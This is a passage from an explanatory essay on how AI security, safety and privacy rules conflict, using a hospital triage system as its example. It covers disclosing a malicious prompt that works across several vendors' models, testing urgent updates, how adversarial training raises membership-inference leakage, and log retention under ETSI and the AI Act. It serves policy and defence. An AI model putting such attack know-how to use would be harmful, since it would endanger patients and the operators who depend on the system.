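If the vendor takes 26 weeks, the chance rises to about 41%.

The arrangement works less well for flaws in models. One malicious prompt may work on models from five companies, and the slowest company can then delay publication. There may also be no fix when the deadline arrives. The researcher could then publish the type of attack, its success rate and its cost, and give the exact wording only to the affected companies and trusted testers. Customers would learn how serious the problem is, but most outsiders couldn't reproduce the attack.

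### Updates and approval

Security staff want to fix a flaw before attackers use it, while safety approval depends on tests of a particular version. ETSI leans towards speed, since it requires updates where possible but merely recommends retesting after major ones.

Rushed updates can do serious damage. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and some hospitals had to postpone operations.

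A hospital can estimate how long to test an update by comparing the expected harm from waiting with the expected harm from installing it untested. Suppose the triage software has a flaw with a 1% chance per day of leading to an attack that harms 20 patients. The expected harm is then 0.2 patients for each day of delay. If an untested update has a 10% chance of a fault that would also harm 20 patients, the expected harm from installing it immediately is 2 patients. Testing that reliably catches such faults is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about ten days. If attackers start exploiting the flaw and the daily risk rises to 10%, that limit falls to one day.

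The hospital may also be able to reduce the danger without changing the model. It could temporarily stop the software from reading referral letters, try the update on one ward first, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and separate versions of their interfaces so that operators can evaluate a change before switching.

Regulators can approve some changes in advance. Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one. The FDA has a similar arrangement for AI in medical devices. Advance approval suits monthly retraining better than an emergency fix for an unexpected attack, although a plan could specify the tests that any emergency fix must pass.

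ETSI's rules on updates can also conflict with secrecy. Operators must tell users before updating a model, but a detailed notice of an urgent fix could reveal an unpatched flaw to attackers. The hospital could announce the update in general terms and explain it afterwards.

### Robustness and membership leakage

Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, can make the model more resistant to evasion. The model learns to give the right answer for each training record and for many slightly changed versions of it. This can make it treat those records differently from new ones, which helps attackers infer whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference.

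Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that defences against adversarial examples multiplied an attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5. How serious the leak is also depends on the attacker's original advantage. For example, if guessing would be right 50% of the time, an attacker who was right 52% of the time without the defence would be right 59% of the time with it.

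Later work found that the trade-off isn't inevitable. In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020), Hayes identified settings where ordinary models overfit (fit their training data too closely) more than robust ones, and others where they overfit less. The amount of training data mattered. Hayes used a simple mathematical task and standard image datasets, so the results are little help in estimating how large a leak to expect from a language model.

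A standard therefore shouldn't assume that a more robust model is less private or equally private. It could require providers to repeat their membership inference tests after adversarial training. A hospital with only a few thousand patient records should take particular care, because models overfit more easily on small datasets.

### How a standard can settle a conflict

A standard or law can state which requirement has priority, as the AI Act does for logs. Under Article 19, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. A stated priority is quick to apply and treats similar companies alike. But the GDPR sets no maximum period for logs, so a hospital that wants to delete them after 30 days still can't be sure it's allowed to. A fixed order will also be wrong in some cases. If privacy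 always came first, the hospital might delete the only record of which patients an attack had harmed.

A joint risk assessment is more flexible. The hospital's security staff, privacy staff and doctors would compare the options together, considering all the harm to patients from leaks, attacks and faulty updates. They might find an option that separate teams would miss, such as splitting the logs. But the process is slow, and there is no agreed way to weigh a leaked diagnosis against a small chance of delayed treatment.

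The outcome also depends on who takes part. In the publishers' case, OpenAI argued for its users' privacy but also had its own reasons to withhold evidence. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the judge noted that no person or organisation in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. An assessment at the hospital should therefore include someone who represents patients and doesn't answer to the vendor.

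The remaining option is to let organisations depart from a rule if they document why. Under ETSI's standard, an operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add other safeguards and share the documentation with users. This allows for unforeseen situations and leaves a record that others can challenge. But a justification is easy to write, and ETSI's example, that there was no other supplier, may be true without making the model safer.

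Documented justifications work much better if someone can reject them. The Tumbler Ridge judge rejected OpenAI's blanket request to seal all the chat logs, calling it "particularly inappropriate", and allowed only narrow redactions. An outside assessor could have similar power over an operator's logs. A standard might set a default retention period of 30 days for message text, require a joint assessment before an operator keeps it longer, and let the assessor order deletion if the reasons are too weak.
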